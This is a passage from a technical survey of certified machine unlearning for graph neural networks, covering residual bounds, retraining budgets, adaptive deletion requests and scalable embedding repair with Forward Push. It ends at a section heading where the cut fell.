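**The size of Δ.** The deleted node's own contribution has length at most 2c, as it does without a graph. In the neighbourhood term, each gradient is ℓ′ times an embedding, so moving the embedding from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ has two effects. It changes the score, which changes ℓ′ by at most $\gamma_1\|w^*\|\|z_i - z_i'\|$, and it also changes the vector that ℓ′ multiplies. Since $\|w^*\|$ is at most c/λ and ℓ′ is at most c₁ in size, the neighbourhood term has length at most

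$$\Big(\frac{c\gamma_1}{\lambda} + c_1\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\|z_i - z_i'\|.$$

The proof still has to limit the total distance Δ that the embeddings move. Two vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart, so Δ is at most 2(m − 1). But the residual bound contains the square of Δ and divides by m − 1 only once. With this limit, the bound would grow with the training set, so the proof needs a limit on Δ that doesn't depend on the number of nodes.

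With random-walk propagation, deleting the features of node m changes only one row of X, so node i's embedding moves by $(P^K)_{im}\,x_m$, where $(P^K)_{im}$ is the share of node m in node i's average. Since $x_m$ has length at most 1, the total distance moved across all nodes is at most the sum of column m of $P^K$. This sum can exceed one, even though each row sums to one, because a well-connected node can have a large share in many averages.

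To bound the column sum, Chien and colleagues rewrite the matrix as

$$P^K = \tilde{D}^{-1}\big(\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1}\big)^K\tilde{D}.$$

The columns of $\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1}$ do sum to one. They describe a random walk in which a walker at node j moves to one of its neighbours or stays put, with equal probability for each option. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a walker who starts at node m is at node i after K steps. Then

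$$\sum_i (P^K)_{im} = d_m\sum_i\frac{p_i}{d_i}.$$

The probabilities sum to one for any number of steps K, and every degree is at least 1 because of the self-loops. The column sum is therefore at most $d_m$ for any K.

It follows that $\|\Delta\| \le 2c + (c\gamma_1/\lambda + c_1)\,d$. Substituting this into the residual bound gives the result for deleted features.

### Deleted edges and deleted nodes

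Deleting an edge changes the averaging matrix from P to P′, and the altered matrix acts in every round of propagation. Chien and colleagues split the change into K parts:

$$P^K - P'^K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P'^{\,k-1}(P - P')P^{K-k}.$$

Deleting the edge between nodes u and v changes only rows u and v of P. Before the deletion, row u has $d_u$ nonzero entries, each equal to $1/d_u$. Afterward, the entry for v is zero and the other $d_u - 1$ entries rise to $1/(d_u - 1)$, so the absolute changes in row u sum to $2/d_u$.

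Later rounds of propagation spread this change to other nodes. By the random-walk argument, they multiply its total size by at most $d_u - 1$, the new degree of node u, so the change at u contributes at most $2(d_u - 1)/d_u$, which is less than 2. The change at v also contributes less than 2, so each of the K parts contributes less than 4, and the embeddings move by at most 4K in total.

The edge bound does not depend on node degree. An edge has less weight in the average of a node with more neighbors, but more nodes then include that node in their own averages, and the two effects cancel.

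Deleting a node removes d − 1 edges at once. The change in each former neighbour's weights contributes less than 2 per round, and the proof allows up to 1 more for the deleted node's own row. The total is therefore at most 2d − 1 per round, or K(2d − 1) over all rounds. Deleting the node also removes its loss term, which adds the same 2c as in the feature case.

In the three-person example, K is 1 and every node has degree 3. The actual movements, from the table of embeddings in the first section, are much smaller than the limits.

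| Deletion | Limit on total movement | Limit in the example | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | d | 3 | 0.6 |
| Edge | 4K | 4 | 0.3 |
| Node | K(2d − 1) | 5 | 0.3 |

The edge and node bounds depend on K because the proof adds up the largest possible effect of each round. The residual bounds contain the square of this total, so they grow roughly with K². The actual change in the embeddings need not grow this way. If a graph stays connected after losing an edge, repeated averaging eventually gives all its nodes one common embedding before the deletion and another after it. These two embeddings differ so little that the total movement levels off as K grows.

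### Why the proof uses plain averages

The step that keeps the embeddings short would fail under the symmetric normalisation in standard SGC. Consider a node with 100 neighbours that have no other links, and suppose that all 101 nodes have the same feature vector, of length 1. The central node's embedding has length 1 under plain averaging but about 7 under the symmetric form, and the Hessian bound would include the cube of this length, about 350. The constant c would also have to be larger, because a node's gradient is proportional to its embedding.

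Under symmetric propagation, the length of node i's embedding is at most $\sqrt{d_i}$ after any number of rounds K, because the K-th power of the symmetric matrix equals $\tilde{D}^{1/2}P^K\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, whose entries in row i sum to at most $\sqrt{d_i}$. Chien and colleagues show that one round can produce an embedding of length up to roughly $\sqrt{d_i}$, but they expect the limit to rise to $d_{\max}^{K/2}$ after K rounds, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest degree in the graph, which is too pessimistic. The $\sqrt{d_i}$ limit is still much worse than 1 for a node with many links.

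Yi and Wei keep the symmetric form and instead follow each feature separately through the graph. Their bound for a deleted feature grows with the square root of the node's degree. Their bound for a deleted edge falls as the endpoints' degrees rise, which suggests that edges between poorly connected nodes are the hardest to delete. The drawback is that their bounds grow with the number of features, which is 1,433 for Cora.

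### A worked example

Take a person with four neighbours, and so a degree of 5 including the self-loop, in a graph with 1,000 training nodes. With Chien and colleagues' default settings of λ = 0.01 and K = 2, the factor $c\gamma_1/\lambda + c_1$ is 25 + 1 = 26. For the deletion of the whole node, the embeddings can move by at most 2 × 9 = 18, so Δ has length at most 2 + 26 × 18 = 470. The residual bound is then

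$$\frac{0.25 \times 470^2}{0.01^2 \times 999} \approx 553{,}000.$$

The residual budget at these settings is about 0.023, so the bound is 24 million times too large. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of training nodes, so we can also calculate how many would be enough to certify one deletion.

| Deletion | Limit on ‖Δ‖ | Residual bound | Training nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record without a graph | 2 | 10 | 440,000 |
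| Node features | 132 | 43,600 | 1.9 billion |
| Edge | 208 | 108,000 | 4.7 billion |
| Whole node | 470 | 553,000 | 24 billion |

The largest graph on which Yi and Wei tested their method, ogbn-papers100M, has 111 million nodes in total. Deleting one person with four links would require a training set more than 200 times that size.

With fewer than about 1.2 million training nodes, the theorem's bound on the residual after the Newton update is larger than the bound for leaving the model unchanged. At the old weights, the gradient on the remaining data is −Δ, so the residual without an update is at most 470. In practice, the update usually reduces the residual a great deal. In the three-person example, the residual falls from 0.13 to about 0.0001, while the theorem's bound for that deletion is about 1,950.

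Adding more noise would not make the bound useful. To hide a residual of 553,000, the entries of the noise vector would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 million. The loss gradients of 1,000 training nodes have a combined length of at most 1,000, so the noise would determine the weights.

### Where the fourth power of λ comes from

These numbers are mainly due to the factor 1/λ⁴, which equals 100 million at λ = 0.01. Two of the four powers come from the inverse Hessian and already appear in Guo and colleagues' bound. They reflect the worst case, in which only the penalty on large weights gives the loss any curvature.

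The other two powers of 1/λ come from the neighbourhood term. Moving an embedding changes a node's score in proportion to the length of the weight vector, which the proof bounds by c/λ, and the residual bound squares this length. At λ = 0.01, the assumed length of 100 accounts for 25 of the 26 in the worked example.

For logistic regression, this limit on the weights is unnecessarily loose. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of ln 2 per node, and the trained model's total loss cannot be higher. The penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w^*\|^2$ is therefore at most ln 2, which gives

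$$\|w^*\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2}{\lambda}}.$$

At λ = 0.01, this limit is 11.8 instead of 100, though the noise term raises it slightly. With this limit, the bound grows roughly as 1/λ³ instead of 1/λ⁴, and the node bound in the worked example falls from 553,000 to about 13,000. Using the sharper value of γ₂ and averaging the Hessian over the step would reduce it to about 2,500. A certificate for a single deletion would still need about 110 million training nodes, so tightening the constants would not make the worst-case bound practical.

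Increasing λ reduces the original bound quickly but harms the model. With λ = 1 and everything else unchanged, the node bound is 0.15, still more than six times the budget. The bound would fit the budget at about λ = 2.3, but the weights would then have length at most 0.43, so the classifier could never give a label a probability above about 61%. Guo and colleagues found that very high values of λ reduce test accuracy because the penalty dominates the loss.

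### Extension to generalised PageRank

SGC uses only the features that result from K rounds of averaging. Generalised PageRank combines the results of every round, from the original features to the K-th average, and learns how much weight to give each. Chien and colleagues cover a linear version, in which each node's embedding is a long vector that joins all of these results:

$$Z = \frac{1}{K+1}\big[X,\; PX,\; P^2X,\; \dots,\; P^KX\big].$$

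A linear classifier on this embedding has separate weights for each round, so it can learn, for instance, to rely mostly on a person's own features.

For deleted features, the residual bound is the same as for SGC. The embedding still has length at most 1, and its total movement is at most the average of the movements in the separate rounds, each of which is at most d by the random-walk argument. Chien and colleagues obtain the edge and node bounds similarly.

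The factor 1/(K + 1) is smaller than needed to keep the embeddings short, since 1/√(K + 1) would be enough. But with the larger factor, the same argument would only bound the total movement by K/√(K + 1) times the degree, which exceeds the degree when K is 2 or more. The smaller factor also shrinks the embeddings while the noise stays the same size, so noise disturbs these models more than it disturbs SGC.

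### Node degree

The node bound grows roughly with the square of the degree. In the worked example, it is about 62,000 for a person with one neighbour and 268 million for a person with 99 neighbours. An upper bound can grow with degree even if the true residual does not, so Chien and colleagues also tested the relationship directly. They deleted each training node in turn from three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed) and from Photo, a graph of products that Amazon customers buy together, with no added noise and λ = 0.0001. Nodes of higher degree tended to leave larger residuals, both for whole-node deletion in SGC and for feature deletion in the PageRank version.

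These results support the direction of the relationship, but the proof gives reasons to expect a weaker dependence than the square. For deleted features, the random-walk formula multiplies the degree by the average of 1/degree over the nodes where the walk ends. If every node has the same degree, the two factors cancel and the column sum is exactly 1, whatever the degree. The sum is large when a well-connected person's neighbours have few other links, and is about 50 in the example with 100 such neighbours and K = 1.

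An operator could calculate this column sum from the graph before training instead of using the degree in its place. In a graph where every node has degree 5, the feature bound in the worked example would fall from 43,600 to about 2,000. That is still far above the budget, but the calculated sum would give a better estimate of which people are hard to delete.

A node's features, as well as its degree, can make it hard to delete. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s and ranked the training images by how far deleting each one would move the weights. Deleting oddly shaped digits would move them most, and deleting typical ones least. On a graph, a node with ordinary features can also be hard to delete, because many other nodes' embeddings include its features.

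Chien and colleagues conclude from the role of degree that an operator who wants never to retrain must choose the noise using the worst-case bound and the expected number of requests, and must refuse to delete nodes with very many links. That refusal would be hard to reconcile with a legal right to erasure, since Article 17 of the GDPR makes no exception for people with many connections.

The alternative is to use data-dependent bounds and retrain when the budget runs out. On the handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues found these bounds to be several orders of magnitude smaller than worst-case bounds. Yi and Wei also found them tighter on Cora for all three kinds of deletion.

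## Handling a sequence of deletions within a residual budget

Chien and colleagues compute a data-dependent bound after each deletion request, add it to a running total, and retrain the model when the total would exceed the residual budget.

### A bound from the actual data

Let s = H⁻¹Δ be the Newton step and Z′ the matrix of training embeddings after the deletion. For all three kinds of request, the residual left by the step satisfies

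$$\|(\bar{H}-H)\,s\| \le \gamma_2\,\|Z'\|\,\|s\|\,\|Z's\|,$$

where ‖Z′‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which Z′ can stretch a vector. Guo and colleagues derived this bound for unconnected records, and Chien and colleagues put embeddings in place of the raw features.

The derivation starts from the Hessian, $Z'^\top D Z' + \lambda(m-1)I$, where the diagonal matrix D holds ℓ″ for each node. The penalty term is the same at all weights, so it cancels from $\bar{H}-H$, and the residual is $Z'^\top(\bar{D}-D)Z's$. Multiplying by $Z'^\top$ stretches a vector by a factor of at most ‖Z′‖. No embedding is longer than 1, so each entry of D changes by at most γ₂‖s‖. The last factor, Z′s, stays as it is.

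The two small examples from earlier sections show how much this helps.

| Deletion | Worst-case bound | Data-dependent bound | Actual residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four unconnected people | 33 | 0.46 | 0.082 |
| Node 1's feature, three linked people | 1,950 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |

In the graph example, most of the improvement comes from Δ. The worst-case proof bounds its length by 12.5, but its actual length is 0.13. Because the bound squares this length, the difference accounts for a factor of about 9,000. The proof also assumes that every embedding has length 1 and points along the step, whereas the embeddings here have length 0.3, which adds another factor of 11. The rest comes from the curvature that the data add to the Hessian. The data-dependent bound also doesn't need the two assumptions about ℓ′ that Chien and colleagues introduced to limit Δ, because the operator computes Δ.

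Most of the computation goes into the Newton step. With m training nodes and d features, forming the Hessian takes about md² multiplications and inverting it takes about d³. For Cora, with 1,208 training nodes and 1,433 features, that is roughly 2.5 billion multiplications to form the Hessian and 3 billion to invert it. Computing the bound then requires only two vector lengths and ‖Z′‖, which the operator can find by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a vector by Z′ and its transpose.

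Guo and colleagues suggest computing the Hessian before any deletion request arrives, so that only the inversion remains. This works less well on a graph, because the operator must also replace the Hessian term of every remaining node whose embedding the deletion changed.

### The running total

Before the first request, the operator computes the embeddings, draws the noise vector b, trains the model and sets a running total to zero. Each request then takes four steps:

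1. Remove the data from the graph and recompute the embeddings.
2. Compute Δ and H at the current weights.
3. Solve for the Newton step and add its residual bound to the total.
4. If the total is within the budget, add the step to the weights. Otherwise discard the step, draw a new noise vector, retrain on the remaining data and reset the total to zero.

Because the check comes before the update, the operator never releases a model whose total is over the budget.

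To see why the bounds add up, let $u_T$ be the gradient of the perturbed loss after T requests. Removing the next person's data changes the gradient at the current weights to $u_T - \Delta$. The Newton step then adds $\bar{H}H^{-1}\Delta$, which gives

$$u_{T+1} = u_T + (\bar{H}-H)H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Each request therefore leaves the old residual in place and adds a new one. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the accumulated residual is at most the sum of the per-request bounds. If every request has the same bound ε′, this sum is Tε′ after T requests. The true residual may be much smaller, since errors that point in different directions partly cancel.

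The sequence below uses invented bounds and the budget of 0.023 that follows from Chien and colleagues' default settings.

| Request | Bound (invented) | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Update |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Update |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | Update |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.026 | Retrain, reset to 0 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Update |

The fourth request would have fitted within the budget if it had come first. Retraining at that point also clears the errors from the first three deletions, because the new model is trained without the four people's data.

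The total grows only because the update does not correct the old residual. An operator who has kept b can compute $u_T$ and take the step $H^{-1}(\Delta - u_T)$. The old residual then cancels, and only the error of the latest step remains. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, analyse full Newton steps of this kind for unconnected records, with fresh noise added to each released model. They prove that one to three steps per deletion are enough to keep the model close to the retrained one, even when users delete a fixed fraction of the data. In ten runs, each deleting 300 of 1,200 records, only 14 of the 3,000 deletions needed further optimisation after three steps.

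The theorem assumes independent Gaussian features, so it doesn't cover graph embeddings, which aren't independent across neighbours. But the cancellation is just algebra, so it works for SGC too. It seems a clear improvement on the 2022 algorithm, although the operator then has to store b and keep it secret.

### What successive releases reveal

Shang and colleagues distinguish between certifying each released model separately and certifying the whole sequence. Chien and colleagues' method certifies only the individual models, because it reuses the same noise vector for every release until the next retraining.

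Suppose an observer has the remaining data and both the original and updated weights. The gradient of the unperturbed loss on the remaining data is −b − Δ at the original weights and −b + u at the updated ones. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the noise b and leaves Δ + u. The observer therefore learns Δ almost exactly, and for an unconnected record Δ reveals the direction of the deleted person's feature vector. Retraining without noise would expose Δ in the same way, so the Newton approximation is not the cause. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) therefore assumes that the operator withdraws each old model on publishing a new one, which is hard to enforce once people have downloaded the weights.

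Certifying the whole sequence requires fresh noise for every release. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, the standard deviation of this noise grows with the square root of the number of releases.

*Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* (2025), which covers graphs with positive and negative edges, adds up the ε and δ of successive requests rather than their residuals. Ten requests with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001 give ε = 1 and δ = 0.001. Adding residuals makes ε grow at the same rate, because ε is proportional to the residual bound when the noise is fixed, but δ stays at 0.0001.

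### Noise, accuracy and the frequency of retraining

The residual budget is proportional to αε. Doubling the noise level α would let all five requests in the invented sequence fit without retraining, but would reduce accuracy somewhat. Raising ε instead has the same effect on the budget without harming accuracy, but it weakens the guarantee. δ matters much less, and reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.000001 shrinks the budget by only 18%.

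Chien and colleagues tested the trade-off on Cora and Citeseer with αε fixed at 0.1, which kept the number of retrainings about the same. A smaller ε then required more noise, and test accuracy fell.

Hub nodes, which have many links, use up the budget quickly because deleting one tends to require a large Newton step. The step appears twice in the data-dependent bound, so a deletion that moves the weights ten times as far in the same direction uses a hundred times as much of the budget. Deleting a single hub can therefore trigger retraining when hundreds of ordinary deletions would not.

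Because the bound grows with the square of the step length, it also matters whether an operator processes several requests in one batch, which Guo and colleagues allow for unconnected records. A batch needs only one Hessian. But if ten similar deletions each push the weights the same way, the combined step is about ten times as long as the step for one deletion, and its bound is about a hundred times as large. The bounds for ten separate updates would add up to only about ten times the bound for one. If the steps point in unrelated directions, a batch and separate updates use about the same amount of the budget. Chien and colleagues leave batches on graphs to future work.

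For Cora's seven subject areas, the operator trains seven classifiers, each separating one area from the rest, and predicts the area whose classifier gives the highest score. The classifiers share their embeddings, so each request needs only one propagation, but each classifier has its own weights, noise vector, Hessian and running total. Deleting a training paper raises all seven totals because every classifier was trained on it.

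If an observer can see all seven classifiers and their noise vectors are independent, the squares of the totals must add up to no more than 0.023². If the totals are equal, each could be at most 0.0086, or 0.0036 for the 40 classes of ogbn-arxiv. These lower limits would require more frequent retraining.

Pan, Chien and Milenkovic (2023), in *Unlearning Graph Classifiers with Limited Data Resources*, apply the same update and the same treatment of classes to graph classification, where each training example is a whole graph. They compute each graph's embedding with a fixed, untrained transform. Deleting a person therefore changes the embedding of only one graph, which removes the main difficulty of node classification.

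### The experiments of 2022

Chien and colleagues tested the algorithm on six datasets, including Cora and ogbn-arxiv. By default, they set K = 2, ε = 1, δ = 0.0001, λ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, and averaged results over five runs. They compared the algorithm with retraining SGC without noise after every request, and with two methods that ignore the graph: retraining on the raw features, and Guo and colleagues' algorithm.

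On Cora, deleting 20% of the nodes cost 0.1% in test accuracy relative to retraining each time, and ran about four times faster. The time includes the retrainings that the budget forced, which show up as spikes in the time per request. Even if the updates had taken no time at all, a fourfold speed-up means that at most about one request in four can have triggered retraining. (Other groups' speed tests come later, in the discussion of running time.)

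A 20% deletion is a demanding test by this field's standards. *CUNO* (2026), which studies mass deletion from graphs, reports that most earlier methods were tested at deletion rates of 5% or less.

Using the graph raised accuracy by 12% over methods that ignore it, with a similar running time. Guo and colleagues' algorithm, which ignores the graph, often took longer in total. Chien and colleagues attribute this to more frequent retraining.

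The results were less steady on other datasets. Chien and colleagues removed up to 55% of the training data from Citeseer, 50% from PubMed and 30% from Photo. Accuracy on PubMed sometimes rose as they removed more data, and accuracy on Photo fluctuated. They point out that a small residual does not measure how well a model generalises.

Noise probably contributed on Photo, where the experiments used α = 10 and λ = 0.0001. With 6,150 training nodes, the penalty gives the loss a curvature of only about 0.6. In a direction where the data add no curvature, noise of that size typically shifts the weights by about 16, compared with 0.008 under the default settings on Cora. The larger budget on Photo therefore came with a much larger disturbance to the weights. The PageRank version of the model also lost accuracy much faster than SGC as deletion requests accumulated on Cora, as expected from its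 smaller embeddings.

### Requests that depend on the released model

The certificate assumes that people's decisions to leave are independent of the noise in the model. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) argue that people may instead request deletion because of what a released model reveals about them. For example, if researchers published an attack that identifies particular people in the training data, those people might all ask to leave. The paper demonstrates the problem for SISA, the sharding method, by constructing sequences of requests on three image datasets after which SISA's models were clearly distinguishable from retrained ones.

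Gupta and colleagues list Guo and colleagues' method among those that are already safe, because such methods perturb the solution after the request arrives. That description fits output noise but not loss noise, which the operator draws before training. Gupta and colleagues themselves warn that guarantees based on training-time randomness generally fail against adaptive requests. Chien and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

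The guarantee can fail when deletion requests depend on the noise vector b, which anyone with the full training data can recover from the original weights. Suppose four people agree to use the signs of b's first two entries to decide which of them leaves, and person 1 leaves if both are positive. If person 1 then asks for deletion, the noise vector in the updated model almost certainly has two positive first entries. In a model retrained with fresh noise, the probability is 25%. At ε = 1, the certificate allows it to rise to 68%, but here it is close to 100%. Ordinary users don't have the training data, so their requests probably depend on b far more weakly, but the formal guarantee isn't limited to such users.

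Gupta and colleagues address this by limiting what the published model reveals about the random numbers used in training. If publication is differentially private with respect to those numbers (rather than the training data), a guarantee for requests fixed in advance extends to adaptive ones, with somewhat larger parameters. Publishing SGC's weights outright does not meet this condition. The operator could instead publish only noisy predictions, or switch to output noise drawn after each request.

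In *Forget Unlearning* (2022), Chourasia and Shah later refined the model of who makes requests, defining a requester by how many earlier releases it can consult and how many records it can change at once. Definitions that assume non-adaptive requests are still popular, according to Cianfarani and Cohen in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026). Shang and colleagues leave adaptive requests to future work.

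Requests can also depend on one another, as when a group of friends leaves a social network together. The running total handles this well, provided the group doesn't base its choices on the noise, because it compares the current model with one retrained without any of the deleted data. Benarroch and colleagues propose a less demanding comparison, in which each request accounts only for its own records. To test it on dependent requests, they planted an artificial user in a handwriting dataset and attacked the model after deleting that user. When they deleted the user in one request, the measured leakage was 0.15, within the certified level of 0.30. When they split the deletion into eight requests and certified each separately, the leakage rose to 0.91. On a graph, where linked people may well leave together, the stricter comparison seems worth its extra demands.

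### Forced retraining

The certificate limits what the weights reveal but not how much computation a deletion takes. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, shows that users can contribute slightly altered data whose later removal uses up an unusually large part of the budget, so the operator has to retrain much more often. The privacy guarantee still holds, but the operator loses the time the method was supposed to save.

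At worst, the operator has to retrain fully for every request, as they would without the method, and also wastes the computation spent on a Newton step each time. That is reassuring only if the operator has enough spare computing power. Collecting requests and retraining once per batch would cap the computation, but the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", which limits how long requests can wait.

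Attackers can also use deletion requests to reduce a model's accuracy, and *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) describes such an attack on GNNs. In Cianfarani and Cohen's image-classification experiments, deleting records chosen for their value to the model did clearly more damage than deleting random ones, even when no data had been altered. Many tests delete random records, so they may overestimate how well a model keeps its accuracy after deletions.

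## Certified deletion on graphs with billions of edges

The certified updates described so far begin by recomputing the embeddings on the reduced graph. This propagation step takes a fraction of a second on a small graph, but nearly as long as full retraining on ogbn-papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million papers and 1.6 billion links. Yi and Wei timed each step on that graph for SGC with K = 2. Propagation took over 6,000 seconds, fitting the classifier under 80, and the Newton update under 20. An operator who repeats the propagation for every request therefore saves about a minute out of nearly two hours.

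In their conference slides, Yi and Wei call this repeated propagation "the primary bottleneck". Their method, ScaleGUN, keeps approximate embeddings and corrects them only where a deletion has a noticeable effect. This saves most of the propagation time but complicates the proof, because the certificate compares the updated model with one retrained on exact embeddings.

### Forward Push

ScaleGUN computes the embeddings with Forward Push, a technique from PageRank, the web-ranking algorithm. Forward Push propagates from one node at a time and skips amounts too small to matter. It handles each feature separately and keeps two numbers for each node at every level k from 0 to K. The reserve $q^{(k)}$ is the current estimate of the node's value after k rounds. The residue $r^{(k)}$ is the amount that has arrived at the node but that the algorithm has not yet passed on. (The residue is unsent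 feature mass, whereas the gradient residual is a gradient of the training loss.)

Initially, the residues at level 0 hold the feature values and everything else is zero. The algorithm finds a node whose residue exceeds a threshold, $r_{\max}$, in absolute value. It adds that residue to the node's reserve, divides it by the node's degree, adds the result to the next-level residue of each neighbour (including the node itself, through its self-loop), and resets the node's residue to zero. It repeats this until no residue exceeds the threshold in absolute value.

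Dividing by the sender's degree corresponds to the matrix $\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1}$. Yi and Wei use the symmetric normalisation. They obtain it by multiplying each node's feature by the square root of its degree beforehand and dividing by that root afterwards.

With a threshold of zero, the embeddings would be exact. Otherwise, the error in one feature's column of embeddings, across all n nodes, satisfies

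$$\|\hat{z} - z\| \le \sqrt{n}\,K\,r_{\max}.$$

Yi and Wei write L for the number of rounds, which is K here. Each of the K levels before the last can leave n residues of size at most $r_{\max}$. These form a vector of length at most $\sqrt{n}\,r_{\max}$, which the remaining rounds cannot lengthen. The published proof includes the claim that $\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1}$ never lengthens a vector. This is false for a hub whose neighbours have few other links, but the result holds with the square-root scaling.

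For ogbn-papers100M, √n is about 10,500. With K = 2, keeping the error to at most 0.01 requires a threshold of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The experiments used 10⁻⁹, almost 500 times smaller, which gives an error of at most 0.00002.

The smaller threshold is necessary because of how Yi and Wei scale the features. They scale each feature so that its absolute values, each multiplied by the square root of the node's degree, sum to at most 1 over the whole graph. These products therefore average at most 9 × 10⁻⁹ per node. At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, at most about 2 million of the 111 million nodes could pass anything on at any level. If the values were spread evenly, the feature's column would have a Euclidean length of about 0.0001, so an estimate of zero everywhere would have an error well below 0.01.

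### Repairing the embeddings after a deletion

At every level above 0, the reserve and residue of node u satisfy

$$q^{(k)}(u) + r^{(k)}(u) = \sum_{t \in N(u)} \frac{q^{(k-1)}(t)}{d_t},$$

where N(u) contains u and its neighbours. The right-hand side is everything that has arrived at u, and the left-hand side divides it into what the algorithm has passed on and what is still waiting. Pushing a residue preserves this equation, but deleting an edge breaks it, because one term disappears from the sum and two degrees change.

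The repair leaves the reserves unchanged and adjusts the residues until the equation holds again. Forward Push then continues from there. *Approximate Personalized PageRank on Dynamic Graphs* (Zhang, Lofgren and Goel, 2016) updated residues in this way after edge insertions and deletions, and *Instant Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Graphs* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GNN embeddings. Both use personalised PageRank, which adds up the results of infinitely many rounds with shrinking weights, so one reserve and one residue per node are enough. SGC uses only the result of round K, so Yi and Wei had to keep a separate reserve and residue per node for each level.

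This example uses the three linked people from the first section, with features 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and sets K = 2 and $r_{\max}$ = 0.1. For simplicity, it omits the square-root scaling and adds everything that reaches the last level to the estimate. Before any deletion, each node's reserve is 0.6 at levels 1 and 2. Someone then asks to delete the edge between nodes 1 and 2.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
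|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 reserve before the deletion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Level 1 residue after the repair | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| Level 1 reserve after pushing | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Final estimate | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.742 |
| Exact value | 0.592 | 0.442 | 0.767 |

The residues at nodes 2 and 3 exceed the threshold, so the algorithm pushes them. The residue of 0.05 at node 1 stays there, and the final estimates for nodes 1 and 3 are each too low by half that amount.

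Node 1's reserve at level 1 is still 0.6, the value it had before the edge was deleted. Running Forward Push from scratch on the reduced graph would have given 0.65. The approximate embeddings therefore still depend slightly on the deleted edge, and the certificate must account for this dependence as well as the error of the Newton step.

The other requests work similarly. To delete a person's features, the operator sets their residue at level 0 to the negative of their reserve. Pushing this negative residue cancels what the algorithm passed on earlier. Deleting a node means deleting all its edges.

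### The cost of a repair

Yi and Wei prove that deleting an edge takes $O(K^2 d)$ time on average, where d is the average degree. This doesn't depend on the number of nodes, so a deletion on a graph of 100 million nodes should take about as long as one on a graph of 100,000 with the same average degree.

The theorem applies only if the deleted edges are random or the operator eventually deletes every edge in the graph. Its proof also assumes that $r_{\max}$ is at least 1/n. For ogbn-papers100M, 1/n is 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the theorem's limit would be up to nine times higher at the threshold actually used.

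The basic repair also has to visit every neighbour of both endpoints, which is slow if either is a hub. ScaleGUN's version for batches of deletions avoids this by multiplying an endpoint's reserve by the ratio of its new degree to its old one. The amount passed to each remaining neighbour then stays the same, so only the endpoints need repair. Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* and trace it to the 2016 work on PageRank.

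Banihashem and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average computation per edge change for any sequence of changes, including one chosen to slow the system down. This limit is weaker than the one for random edges because it grows in inverse proportion to the error tolerance, and it applies to PageRank-style propagation instead of a fixed number of rounds. But deletion requests are not random in practice, so a guarantee that covers any sequence would be more useful to an operator.

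### A certificate for exact embeddings

Write D′ for the reduced data with exact embeddings and $\hat{D}'$ for the same data with approximate ones. ScaleGUN computes the gradient change Δ, the Hessian and the Newton step entirely from approximate embeddings. The theorem that turns a small gradient residual into a certificate needs the gradient on D′, which the operator never computes. Yi and Wei connect the two with the triangle inequality:

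$$\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\| \le \underbrace{\|\nabla L(w^-; \hat{D}')\|}_{\text{update part}} + \underbrace{\|\nabla L(w^-; D') - \nabla L(w^-; \hat{D}')\|}_{\text{approximation part}}.$$

The update part is the same kind of residual as before, $(\bar{H} - H)H^{-1}\Delta$, computed on the approximate embeddings. The approximation part is the difference between two gradients at the same weights, and it shrinks as the embedding error shrinks.

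The bound on Δ depends on how far a deletion moves the exact embeddings, which can be calculated from the residues left by the repair step. With a threshold of zero, there are no residues before the deletion, so the residues after the repair are exactly the changes that still have to spread through the graph. In the three-person example, these are 0.05, −0.25 and 0.2 at level 1.

Let F be the number of features, m the number of training nodes, and η = √n K $r_{\max}$ the limit on the embedding error. With the same constants for the loss as before, set $B = c\gamma_1 F/\lambda + c_1\sqrt{Fm}$. After the deletion of an edge between u and v, the gradient residual is at most

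$$\frac{4c\gamma_1 F}{\lambda m} + B\left[\eta + \frac{2\gamma_1 F}{\lambda m}\left(2\eta + \frac{4}{\sqrt{d_u}} + \frac{4}{\sqrt{d_v}}\right)\right].$$

After the deletion of node u, it is at most

$$\frac{4c\gamma_1 F}{\lambda (m-1)} + B\left[\eta + \frac{2\gamma_1 F}{\lambda (m-1)}\left(2\eta + 4\sqrt{d_u} + \sum_{w \in N(u)}\frac{4}{\sqrt{d_w}}\right)\right].$$

The product Bη comes from the approximation part. Since B grows with √m, Yi and Wei recommend a threshold on the order of 1/√(mn) to keep this product from growing with the training set. For ogbn-papers100M, which has 1.2 million training nodes, this threshold is about 9 × 10⁻⁸.

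These worst-case bounds are no more practical than those for exact embeddings. The experiments on ogbn-papers100M used λ = 10⁻⁸ and 128 features, which makes B about 3.2 billion. Bη alone is about 67,000, and the full bound for an edge between two nodes of degree 15 is about 35 trillion. But the residual budget is only 3.4 when the noise level α is 15, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001.

### The bound that decides when to retrain

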